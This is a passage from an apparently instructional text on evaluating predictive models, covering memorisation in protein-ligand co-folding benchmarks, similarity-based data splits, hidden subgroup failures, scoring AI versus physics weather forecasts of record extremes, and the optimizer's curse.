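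A very crude method gives more direct evidence of memorisation. It takes the most similar training structure, puts the new ligand where the old one was, and adjusts it slightly to avoid collisions. For familiar structures, it was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, particularly when only the ligand's position was scored. Both methods were allowed the best of 25 attempts. The crude method can't be used in practice, because finding the most similar structure requires already knowing the correct one, but it suggests how much of the models' success could come from copying.

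Adding training data did not change the pattern. Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on structures released up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 to its predecessor's training data. More of the test structures were therefore similar to its training data, but Boltz-2 did no better than its predecessor on the rest.

Some information about the benchmark may have reached AlphaFold 3 despite the date cut-off. Reviewers of the preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) noted that AlphaFold 3's developers used structures from after September 2021 to choose between versions of the model. Some of those structures may also be in the benchmark, which would slightly inflate AlphaFold 3's score.

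The unfamiliar end of this curve is uncertain too. In the version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which leaves out ligands that are common in the training data, the least similar bin has 76 structures and the most similar has 477. A 20% success rate on 76 structures is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, which is enough to obscure most differences between models in this bin, but not all. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug design company that helped to create AlphaFold 3, announced in February that its new system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy there. Clinical Laboratory International gives the figures as 50% and 23.3%, so the new system still fails on about half of the least familiar structures. The steep decline therefore comes from particular models rather than from the problem itself, and a safety case based on one model's curve needs a new curve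 when the model changes.

### Choosing the right kind of similarity

A second large test seems to contradict the first. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) measured how 551 ligands bind to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a target for antiviral drugs. They had not published any of these structures, so no model could have trained on them. The measurement was clear enough to judge a prediction in 489 cases.

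AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. Kim and colleagues then compared each ligand with the most similar one in the training data, using two measures of chemical structure, and found no meaningful relation between similarity and AlphaFold 3's error. AlphaFold 3 placed some ligands within 1 ångström even though they had little resemblance to any training molecule.

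Much of the conflict can be explained by the fact that the ligands were new but the protein was not. As many as 326 of the group's earlier molecules were in public databases before the models' cut-off dates, so the training data could have included the same pocket many times. Most of the new ligands also belong to four chemical families and bind the pocket at the same few points. Molecules with different chemical structures can still sit in a pocket in much the same way. Škrinjar and colleagues would count such molecules as close because they measured similarity of pose, while Kim and colleagues would not because they measured similarity of chemical structure. The Mac1 result is therefore good evidence that the models can handle new molecules in a well-studied pocket, but much weaker evidence that they can handle new pockets or new ways of binding.

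The models did much worse when this familiar protein took an unusual shape. Mac1 occasionally changes shape to accommodate a ligand. In one rare shape, part of the protein's backbone is twisted, and in another, a loop swings open by about 8 ångströms. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of the 19 twisted shapes and none of the 20 open ones, and it predicted a twist in eight cases where there was none. It still put many of these ligands in the right place, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the models learn typical patterns of contact and not the underlying physics. The predictions are probably good enough for a chemist who only wants to know where the ligand sits, but not for one who wants to design a drug that exploits the open shape, and you can't see this failure from the 70% success rate.

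Kim and colleagues also tested whether AlphaFold 3 could identify which molecules bind at all, using laboratory results for 2,340 molecules tested against three other proteins. On Mac1, the model's confidence had separated correct poses from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.76. When used to predict whether a molecule binds, the same score had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.56 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The proteins, the molecules and the task had all changed, so it isn't clear which change lowered the AUROC. An evaluator who checked only the similarity of the molecules would have missed the change of task.

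An evaluator can choose a measure of similarity by testing several. With the right measure, error rises steadily as cases become less similar to the reference data, at least for the output the decision depends on. If error stays flat, either the model is robust to that kind of difference or the test cases all resemble the reference data in some other way. The Mac1 ligands show how easily such resemblance can be mistaken for robustness.

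### When the distance can't be calculated

The similarity measure in Runs N' Poses compares the true pose with poses in the training data, so it can be calculated only once the true pose is known. It can explain a model's errors afterwards, but chemists can't use it to decide whether to trust a new prediction. They can calculate chemical similarity and protein sequence similarity beforehand, but these predict accuracy less well.

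Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, propose a substitute. Co-folding models involve chance, so repeated runs on the same input give different poses. If a model puts the ligand in nearly the same place every time, the prediction is more likely to be right. For each of N = 25 predictions, their score takes the distances δ to the three most similar predictions, caps each at T = 2 ångströms, and averages:

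S = 1 − (1/3N) Σᵢ Σₘ min(δᵢₘ, T) / T

The index i runs over the predictions and m over the three distances. The score is at least 0.9 if every prediction has three others within 0.2 ångströms, and 0 if no prediction has another within 2 ångströms.

Across seven models, this score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.866. The AUROC was 0.771 for the Runs N' Poses measure, even though that measure uses the answer, and 0.757 for the models' own confidence in the fit between ligand and protein. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 96.1% of predictions were correct, compared with 5.8% in the tenth with the least.

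The cases where the two measures disagree are the most informative. When agreement was high and similarity low, 169 of 205 predictions were correct (82%), compared with only 65 of 212 (31%) when similarity was high and agreement low. Broster and colleagues suggest that a model may learn patterns nobody has thought to include in a measure of similarity, so two cases can look equally familiar to a chemist even though one is much harder for the model. Khurshid and colleagues also see the ability to reflect such patterns as an advantage of model-based measures.

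A model's repeated predictions can agree and still be wrong. Comparing them with a different model's predictions may not help much, because Kim and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 tended to make large errors on the same Mac1 ligands. The agreement score has been tried only on proteins with small molecules, and a user would still have to choose a threshold and test it. The score's exact formula seems to matter little, since the plain average distance between predictions has an AUROC of 0.848.

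### How to split the data

All of these curves need test cases at a range of distances from the training data, but the usual way of choosing test cases, a *random split*, rarely provides that range. The evaluator shuffles the data and sets aside, say, a fifth for testing. If the data contain groups of close relatives, most test cases will have relatives in the training set. A test case from a group of five has no relatives there only if the other four also land in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 1 in 600. For a group as large as the 171 structures of one coronavirus protein, this would practically never happen. A model that memorised its training data would therefore do very well on such a test.

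A *time-based split* trains the model on older data and tests it on newer data. This is closer to how people use models, and it keeps later data out of training. But new data often resemble old data. Every structure in Runs N' Poses came out after the training cut-off, yet 75% of the ligands are more than 50% similar to something in the training data. For PoseBusters, an earlier benchmark that many developers use, the figure is 87%. Škrinjar and colleagues think this similarity explains the high scores that models usually get on PoseBusters.

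In a *cluster-based split*, the evaluator groups similar cases and puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This makes the test cases unfamiliar, as long as the groups capture the right kind of similarity. Developers often treat proteins as different if their sequences are less than 40% identical. Škrinjar and colleagues found that many proteins this rule treats as different have the same overall shape, pocket and way of binding. AlphaFold 3's developers used a limit of 85% on the chemical similarity of ligands, which also lets close matches through.

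The hardest split isn't always the right one for testing a model. Chemists often improve a drug by making a long series of small changes to one molecule, so they need the model to be accurate on close relatives of known structures. A cluster-based split would understate its accuracy for that work, and a time-based split would probably suit them better. A group looking for a drug against a newly discovered protein does need a cluster-based split. Reporting accuracy by distance from the reference data is useful to both groups, provided the test set has enough cases at each distance.

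### Adjusting the average to a new mix of cases

The correction for targeted sampling, which weights each group's result by its share of real cases, also works for similarity bins. The table below merges Polaris's eight bins into four. The success rates are invented, but they follow the general shape of the published curves. The last column is the mix of cases that a project on a little-studied protein might expect.

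| Similarity to training data | Structures in benchmark | Share of benchmark | Assumed success rate | Share of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 182 | 9% | 30% | 50% |
| 30–50% | 421 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 50–70% | 665 | 32% | 70% | 15% |
| 70–100% | 805 | 39% | 85% | 5% |

The average over the benchmark is 68%. For the project it is

0.50 × 30% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.05 × 85% ≈ 45%

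From the same test results, the model's estimated accuracy is two in three for the benchmark average but less than half for the project. The project estimate is also less certain, with a 95% margin of nearly 4 points either way instead of about 2, because half its weight rests on 182 structures. Both margins assume that the structures are independent, so the real margins are larger.

Reweighting also requires the project to know what share of its cases falls in each similarity bin. If the similarity measure depends on the true pose, the project can only estimate those shares from structures measured in earlier projects. Reweighting corrects only for differences in the kind of similarity the evaluator chose to measure, so it assumes that cases in a given bin are as hard in the project as in the benchmark. The Mac1 results suggest how this assumption can fail, since ligands at the same chemical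 distance from the training data can be easy in one pocket and hard in another.

### Checking a model without new answers

Once a model is in use, the true answers for its inputs may take months to arrive, or never come. *Suitability Filter* (2025) presents a way to check without those answers whether a classifier's accuracy has dropped too far. The method works on a batch of cases, not on single cases.

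The filter starts from *suitability signals*, features of the classifier's output that tend to change when the classifier is likely to be wrong, such as the probability it gives its preferred answer and the gap between its two highest-scoring answers. The evaluator fits a small second model on reference data with known answers, which uses these signals to estimate the probability that the classifier is right. The evaluator then averages that probability separately over a labelled test set and the new, unlabelled batch.

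The evaluator sets the largest drop in accuracy they would accept, say 3 percentage points, and the filter passes the new batch only if a larger drop is statistically unlikely. Suppose each set has 2,000 cases, and the average estimated probability of a correct answer falls from 90% to 88.5%. If the standard error of that difference is 0.6 points, the drop could plausibly be as large as 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 2.5 points, so the batch passes. With 500 cases in each set, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and the upper limit about 3.5, so the batch would fail even though the estimated drop is the same. An ordinary test for a difference would pass the batch unless there was significant evidence of a change, so a small batch would nearly always pass.

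The filter is useful when the inputs have changed but the right answer for any given input has not. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the images may become blurrier and the model less confident, and the filter can detect that. It can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers. Suppose a factory switches to an alloy in which small gas bubbles, formerly harmless, now weaken the weld. The X-ray images look the same as before, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, and none of the signals change even though accuracy falls.

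A method that sees only the model's inputs and outputs cannot detect whether the right answers have changed, because its data are the same either way. The ranges from split conformal prediction lose their guarantee for the same reason. An operator therefore needs some fresh cases with trusted answers. Even a small random sample would help. The operator could combine it with the model's predictions on the unlabelled cases, as in the method for correcting an AI judge.

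A subtler weakness is that the second model learned what the signals mean from reference data, and models are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The filter is therefore probably most dependable for moderate shifts and least dependable for the drastic ones an operator would most want to catch. It makes sense to combine it with a distance cut-off, since a batch full of very distant cases is suspect even if the model is confident about them.

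### From synthetic text to real conversations

A model can still perform well on unfamiliar cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes that flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes were trained on synthetic text because real examples are scarce and often private. Their mean AUROC on unseen datasets of real text was above 0.91.

Artificial examples differ considerably from real conversations in wording and format, so a strict cut-off based on those differences might have ruled the probes out before anyone tested them. One likely reason the probes worked is that, although they were trained on synthetic data, their inputs are activations from a language model trained on an enormous amount of real text. That model may represent an invented medical emergency and a real one in much the same way. If so, the relevant distance is between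 activations, just as the relevant distance for a ligand was between poses rather than chemical formulas.

That explanation is plausible, but a good average doesn't prove it. A probe can have a good mean over several datasets and still do badly on one of them, and an operator would still have to set a threshold on conversations like those the system will receive. Tests on real data from several sources justify some trust in these probes. An operator with a new kind of user, or a new language, would need to test them again.

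## Why the average score can hide the cases that matter most

A model can do much worse than its average on cases that look quite ordinary, as well as on unfamiliar ones. If the ordinary-looking cases it fails on are rare, they will hardly change its average score.

To see why, divide the cases into regions that don't overlap, such as types of weld or ranges of temperature. If region g holds a share π_g of all cases and the model's error rate there is R_g, the overall error rate is

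R = Σ_g π_g × R_g

Suppose a model is right about every ordinary case, and ordinary cases make up 99.5% of the total. The other 0.5% are the critical region, where a mistake would cause serious harm, and there the model is right only a fifth of the time. Its accuracy is

99.5% × 100% + 0.5% × 20% = 99.6%

A second model gets 99% of the ordinary cases and all of the critical ones right, for an accuracy of about 99.0%. In 100,000 cases, the first model makes 400 mistakes, all of them critical, and the second makes 995, none of them critical. The first model has the better score, but it is the better choice only if a critical mistake does less than about 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

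To expose the difference, the evaluator has to calculate the accuracy in the critical region separately.

### A subgroup nobody had labelled

That calculation is possible only if the evaluator knows which cases belong to the region. Often nobody has recorded this. The best-known example comes from chest X-rays. A *pneumothorax* is air trapped between a lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model trained to detect pneumothorax on a large public collection of X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for patients without one.

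Most of the pneumothorax patients in the test set already had a chest drain, so the model had probably learned to look partly for the drain. Doctors already know about those patients, so a hospital would want the model to find the ones without a drain, and it did much worse on them. The labels recorded only whether a pneumothorax was present, so someone had to check the images for drains to score the two groups separately.

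To look for groups of cases that the average score hides, an evaluator can ask an expert to list the important ones in advance, read the model's mistakes for a pattern, or have a program sort similar cases into clusters. The expert's list is the best place to start in a safety decision, because a radiologist, for example, can say which patients would come to harm without seeing any of the model's outputs. But an expert may not think of everything a model could pick up on, and reading the mistakes may reveal a group missing from the list.

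### Record-breaking weather

People can agree on which cases matter and still disagree about how to measure performance on them, as in weather forecasting. Traditional forecasts come from solving the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one day's conditions lead to the next. The AI models now match or beat traditional forecasts on average error with a small fraction of the computation, and weather services already use them. But forecasts of extreme events save the most lives.

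In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells. They counted a heat record whenever a cell's temperature exceeded its highest value for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. They defined cold and wind records in the same way.

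In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records. Each cell has two readings a day, so about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record. Even if a model's squared error were ten times as large on heat records as on other readings, the records would raise its overall error by less than 1%.

Across all readings, every AI model except Pangu-Weather forecast temperature better than HRES at most *lead times* (how far ahead the forecast looks), and all of them forecast wind better at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat every AI model at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrower beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018, and also when Zhang and colleagues defined records over a moving 31-day window instead of a calendar month.

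The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. The further a temperature rose above the old record, the more the models underestimated it, as though their forecasts were capped near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to *extrapolation*, since a model trained only on past weather has no examples beyond the old record, whereas the equations of physics still hold there. They recommend that weather services keep running both AI and physics-based models.

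### The forecaster's dilemma

The main test in that study used only the readings that turned out to be records. It therefore ignored false alarms, which happen only when there is no record. A forecaster who wants a good score on such a test should predict records all the time. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C. On 100 days with the same weather pattern, the temperature reaches 42°C on 10 days and 36°C on the other 90, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. The average is 36.6°C. One forecaster predicts the average every day, and another predicts 42°C every day. A third runs a realistic simulation, which gives 42°C on a random tenth of the days and 36°C on the rest.

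| Daily forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days only | Threshold-weighted error, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 36.6°C | 3.2 | 29.2 | 0.4 |
| Always 42°C | 32.4 | 0 | 18.0 |
| One simulated outcome | 6.5 | 32.4 | 2.2 |

The second forecaster has a perfect score on record days after 90 false alarms in 100 days. The measure in that column is *outcome-weighted squared error*:

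Σ rᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the forecast, yᵢ is the temperature that occurred, and rᵢ is 1 if that temperature broke the record and 0 if it didn't. This measure penalises misses and hits that get the temperature wrong. It is lowest when the forecast is the average temperature on record days, regardless of how likely a record is.

The last column shows *threshold-weighted squared error*, which covers all days but counts only the part of each error that lies above the record. Let d be the forecast minus the record, and e the actual temperature minus the record.

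| Forecast | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Record (a hit) | (d − e)² |
| No record | Record (a miss) | e² |
| Record | No record (a false alarm) | d² − 2de |
| No record | No record | 0 |

This removes the incentive to predict records every day, but it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. If the forecast is 2 degrees below the record and the outcome is 2 degrees above it, the penalty is 4. If the forecast is 2 degrees above and the outcome is 2 degrees below, the penalty is 12. The factor of three comes from the algebra, not from the harm either mistake does. For a heatwave warning, most people would presumably want a miss to count more than a false alarm.

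### The same forecasts under different scores

In October, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters in practice by scoring the same forecasts in several ways. Zhang was also the lead author of the study that had favoured HRES. The new paper compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, using forecasts for one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. All four models were tested on the same records and against the same reference data.

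HRES was generally the best of the four models on outcome-weighted error and Pangu-Weather the worst, as in the earlier study. On threshold-weighted error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. HRES had no consistent lead on a third score, which first corrects each model's systematic errors.

The models' mistakes explain most of this. The published rates work out as follows for every 100 heat records that occurred:

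| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES made about twice as many false alarms as misses, while each AI model missed far more records than it falsely predicted. Outcome-weighted error leaves out false alarms, which account for 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error on heat records. Misses usually account for the largest part of the AI models' threshold-weighted error. The exception is GraphCast on heat records, where 30 false alarms add more to the error than 70 misses, partly because false alarms carry a heavier penalty.

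A warning service can choose its own weights. HRES catches 26 more heat records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better source of warnings if missing a record does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is surely much higher for a deadly heatwave, but it might not be for an operator who would shut down a railway at each alarm.

This comparison assumes that the service warns only when the forecast exceeds the record. It could instead warn whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree of the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms. A fair comparison of how well the models' forecasts distinguish records from other cases would set a separate warning level for each model.

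### What the objection leaves unexplained

Zhang and colleagues included two checks against the forecaster's dilemma. In the first, they raised and lowered each model's forecasts to get the full range of trade-offs between misses and false alarms. When HRES and an AI model caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's alarms were real. In the second, they kept only the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had smaller errors. This check avoids the dilemma, but it leaves out all the records that GraphCast failed to forecast.

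Biegert and colleagues studied a similar question and reached a different conclusion. They split each model's threshold-weighted error into a part due to poor calibration and a part that reflects how well the forecasts distinguish one case from another. The models were generally similar at distinguishing cases, and most of the difference in their error came from calibration. The two studies used different years and partly different models, and in the first, HRES and the AI models were scored against different reference data. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

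Critics of the first study also point out that developers usually train the AI models to minimise squared error. This teaches the models to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, as the first forecaster in the example does, while HRES gives one simulated future, like the third forecaster. The average is rarely as extreme as a record, so the AI models' forecasts look too mild.

That explains well why they predict so few records, but not why HRES did better on record days. In the example, the simulated forecast has a larger error on those days than the average forecast (32.4 against 29.2), because it breaks the record on random days unrelated to the real ones. This is true in general when two forecasters have the same information, so HRES must have had some other advantage. For heat, it forecast 52% more records than occurred, which lowers outcome-weighted error. For cold and wind,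 it forecast about the right number and still generally did best. One possible reason is that the AI models did worse than even a true average would, as they would if they extrapolate badly. Another is that the reference data, which come from the same system as HRES, slightly favour it, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge. The original explanation may therefore be partly right, even though the main test for it was flawed.

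### Forecasting the probability of a record

None of the three forecasters in the example tells the town that there is a 10% chance of a record, which is what it needs to know. By the formula for the action threshold, a 10% chance justifies a warning if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. People who weigh those harms differently could all use the same probability, but a single temperature suits only some of them.

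A simple way to score probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the example, always saying 10% scores 0.09, always saying 0% scores 0.10, and always saying 100% scores 0.90. The honest forecast of 10% scores best, even with the days without a record included in the average.

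To extend this to how hot it gets, an evaluator can add up the same squared differences over every temperature above a threshold t:

∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. This score is the *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score*. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that give only single numbers, turning each number into probabilities based on what had happened when the same model gave higher or lower forecasts for the same place. With forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed between milder extremes and records. But the conversion used the same outcomes that the forecasts were then scored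 against, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, which is more than a forecaster could have extracted from them at the time.

The more direct approach is to test models that give probabilities. Weather services run a physics model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an *ensemble*, and use the share of runs that break the record as the probability. AI models can now produce ensembles too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble on heat forecasts for 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead.

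Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before using them, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the physics ensemble, which was 14% better than the original. The learned models' advantage held on every continent but varied a lot, and in Australia WeatherGen was only 1 or 2% better than the physics ensemble on records.

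They also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble, which a forecaster relying on that ensemble would not have expected. Depending on the lead time, the physics ensemble missed 39–45% of records in this way, and WeatherNext2 missed 9–17%. But the count includes only days on which a record occurred, so it has the same defect as outcome-weighted error. An ensemble can do well on it by predicting a very wide range of temperatures every day. The corrected physics ensemble missed only 9–16%, as few as WeatherNext2, but records occurred just 72% as often as it had forecast, compared with about 97% for WeatherNext2. The evidence for the AI ensembles therefore comes mainly from the Brier scores and the calibration, and the missed records are a useful illustration.

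### Which records count

Records are also uncertain because the temperature data behind them are uncertain. Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers use estimates that combine measurements with a physics model. Two common estimates often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records for 2022 in ECMWF's operational data and 622,799 in ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close to each other in time and place.

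The ranking depends on which dataset the evaluator uses. With the operational data, both AI ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble. With ERA5, the physics ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead, and the AI ensembles were better at three and a half days. An AI model picks up the peculiarities of its training data, and these count as skill or error depending on the data used to evaluate it.

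To settle the question, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext2 was still ahead on records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are expected, because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast cell can be 28 kilometres across. For a town that wants to know how often forecasts will miss record heat, the 50% is still more useful than the 9–17%.

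For heat up to five days ahead, the evidence now favors the AI ensembles, but it covers only one year and one kind of extreme, and does not carry over to cold, wind or storms. It also does not justify issuing a warning whenever a single AI forecast exceeds the record, since that method missed at least 70% of heat records in 2022. Running both kinds of model still seems sensible.

The dispute has lessons for anyone who measures a model's local performance. An evaluator can select test cases by their outcome to measure how many dangerous cases a model catches, as long as they also measure false alarms on the rest. A company that tests a monitor only on transcripts of real attacks will favor whichever monitor raises the most alarms. The evaluator should also deliberately choose how much weight to give missed cases relative to false alarms, because every score weights the two, even if nobody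 chose the weights. Finally, the evaluator should check the reference data most closely in the critical region, where two respectable sources may agree on only half of the cases.

### Humanity's First Exam

An average can also hide inconsistency, where a model gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*).

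The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a question family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model got at least one answer right in every family, so all five had some ability on these tasks but were not reliable.

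Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is therefore little evidence of any further weakness, but it is more relevant to a task that succeeds only if every step does. With 97% accuracy per label, a robot that had to read 20 labels correctly would succeed only about 54% of the time.

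Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on these than on text questions. Someone choosing a model to read gauges in a factory would want the score for visual questions rather than the average. Even that score would not estimate the error rate in use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be.

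### When the average is a fair guide

An average is the right measure when every mistake of the same size does the same harm. For example, an electricity company that pays the same amount for each unit by which it misjudges demand can add up its errors over the year, regardless of when they happened. The average also gives a fair idea of the model's performance in each region if the model does about equally well in all of them, but the evaluator has to measure the regions at least once to find that out.

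In some cases a very good average is enough by itself. No region can contribute more than the whole error, so

R_g ≤ R / π_g

If a decision can tolerate an error rate of up to 5% in a critical region that holds 20% of cases, an overall error rate of 1% guarantees that the region stays within that limit. If the region holds only 0.5% of cases, the same guarantee requires an overall error rate of at most 0.025%. The model with 99.6% accuracy has an overall error rate of 0.4%, which allows an error rate of up to 80% in the critical region, and its actual error rate there was 80%.

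The average can also be enough to choose between two models if one is at least as good as the other in every region, because its average will then be at least as good whatever the mix of cases. When each model is better in some regions, as with HRES and the AI models, the choice depends on how much each region matters.

### Searching many subgroups

An evaluator who calculates error rates for many subgroups, to find weaknesses the average hides, will see some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% everywhere, and an evaluator splits 1,000 test cases into 40 groups of 25. The chance that a particular group has six or more errors, a rate of at least 24%, is about 3%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does is 74%, so an evaluator who reports the worst group will probably report a weakness that doesn't exist.

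Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The strictest common method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the usual 5% limit by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 groups would have to pass a limit of 0.125%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The evaluator sorts the m results from the smallest *p-value* (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance) to the largest, and finds the last one for which

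p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

That result and all those before it count as findings. Wessel and colleagues used this method on 420 comparisons with the physics ensemble, covering different models, scores, thresholds and lead times. All 420 passed the corrected test, whereas only about 21 would have passed an uncorrected 5% test by chance if there had been no real differences. The comparisons all concern the same year's weather, so they are not 420 separate confirmations, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall pattern.

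A strict correction can do harm in a safety decision because it reduces false findings by making real weaknesses harder to detect. A false finding usually leads to some extra testing, while an overlooked weakness may lead to deaths. It therefore makes sense to flag subgroups by a lenient standard and then test the flagged ones on fresh cases. If the group of 25 with six errors has a true error rate of 10%, testing another 200 cases from that group will almost certainly show it.

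A company does not need to correct for multiple tests if it approves a model only when every subgroup on a fixed list separately shows an acceptably low error rate. A model with one bad subgroup can then be approved only if that subgroup passes by chance, and testing each subgroup at 95% confidence keeps the probability of this to 5% or less, however long the list is. However, a longer list makes a good model more likely to fail on some subgroup by chance. The company therefore has a reason to list only subgroups in which a mistake would do serious harm, and to write the list before seeing any results.

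## What happens when the decision selects cases where the model is wrong

Most of the tests described so far use cases that don't depend on the model's output, but in many decisions people use the model to choose the case. Suppose a battery maker has 1,000 recipes for an electrolyte, the liquid inside a battery, and a model that predicts the temperature at which each one catches fire. The company uses the recipe with the highest predicted temperature. A recipe is more likely to be chosen if its prediction is too high, so the chosen recipe's prediction is probably too high, even though the model's errors may average zero over all 1,000 recipes.

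The option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) works out how large the effect can be when a model replaces experiments in the search for new materials, chemicals or AI designs. It judges a choice by its *regret*, the value of the best available candidate minus the value of the one the model chose.

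### A near-perfect score and the worst possible choice

Suppose there are 10,000 recipes, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. The model predicts every value exactly, except that it gives one worthless recipe a score of 1.1. Its R² is

1 − 4 × 1.1² / 10,000 ≈ 0.9995

This is almost perfect, but the company picks the worthless recipe because it has the highest score. The regret is 1, the largest possible. Ma and Zhao prove that the same thing can happen at any R² below 1.

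A model can also predict values badly and still make the right choice. If two recipes are worth 0 and 1 and the model predicts 0 and 10, its R² is −161, far worse than predicting the average every time, but it still picks the right recipe.

Two models can have the same mean squared error but lead to different choices. Suppose one recipe in 100 is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. One model is off by 0.2 on every recipe, so it scores the good one at 0.8 or more and the others at 0.2 or less. Another is exact on 99 recipes but gives a worthless one a score of 2. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, but picking the highest-scoring recipe selects the good one under the first model and the worthless one under the second.

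The quality of a model's choice depends on how it ranks the candidates. Ma and Zhao show that the choice is within ε of the best for every set of candidates if and only if the model scores the better of two candidates higher whenever their true values differ by more than ε. This result concerns worst cases, so it proves only that a high R² can't guarantee a good choice. It doesn't show how often accurate models choose badly.

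### How much the winner is overrated

If the errors average zero and large ones are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overrating of the winner among N candidates is at most

2σ√(ln N)

For 1,000 candidates, this bound is about 5.3σ. The expected overrating is lower, about 3.2σ, if all the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. The table gives both figures for a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 10°C.

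| Recipes compared | Expected overrating if all are equally good | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15°C | 30°C |
| 100 | 25°C | 43°C |
| 1,000 | 32°C | 53°C |
| 1,000,000 | 49°C | 74°C |

The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates, increasing by only about 50% from 1,000 candidates to a million. But a model that occasionally makes enormous errors doesn't meet the assumption, and its top-rated candidate could be overrated by much more.

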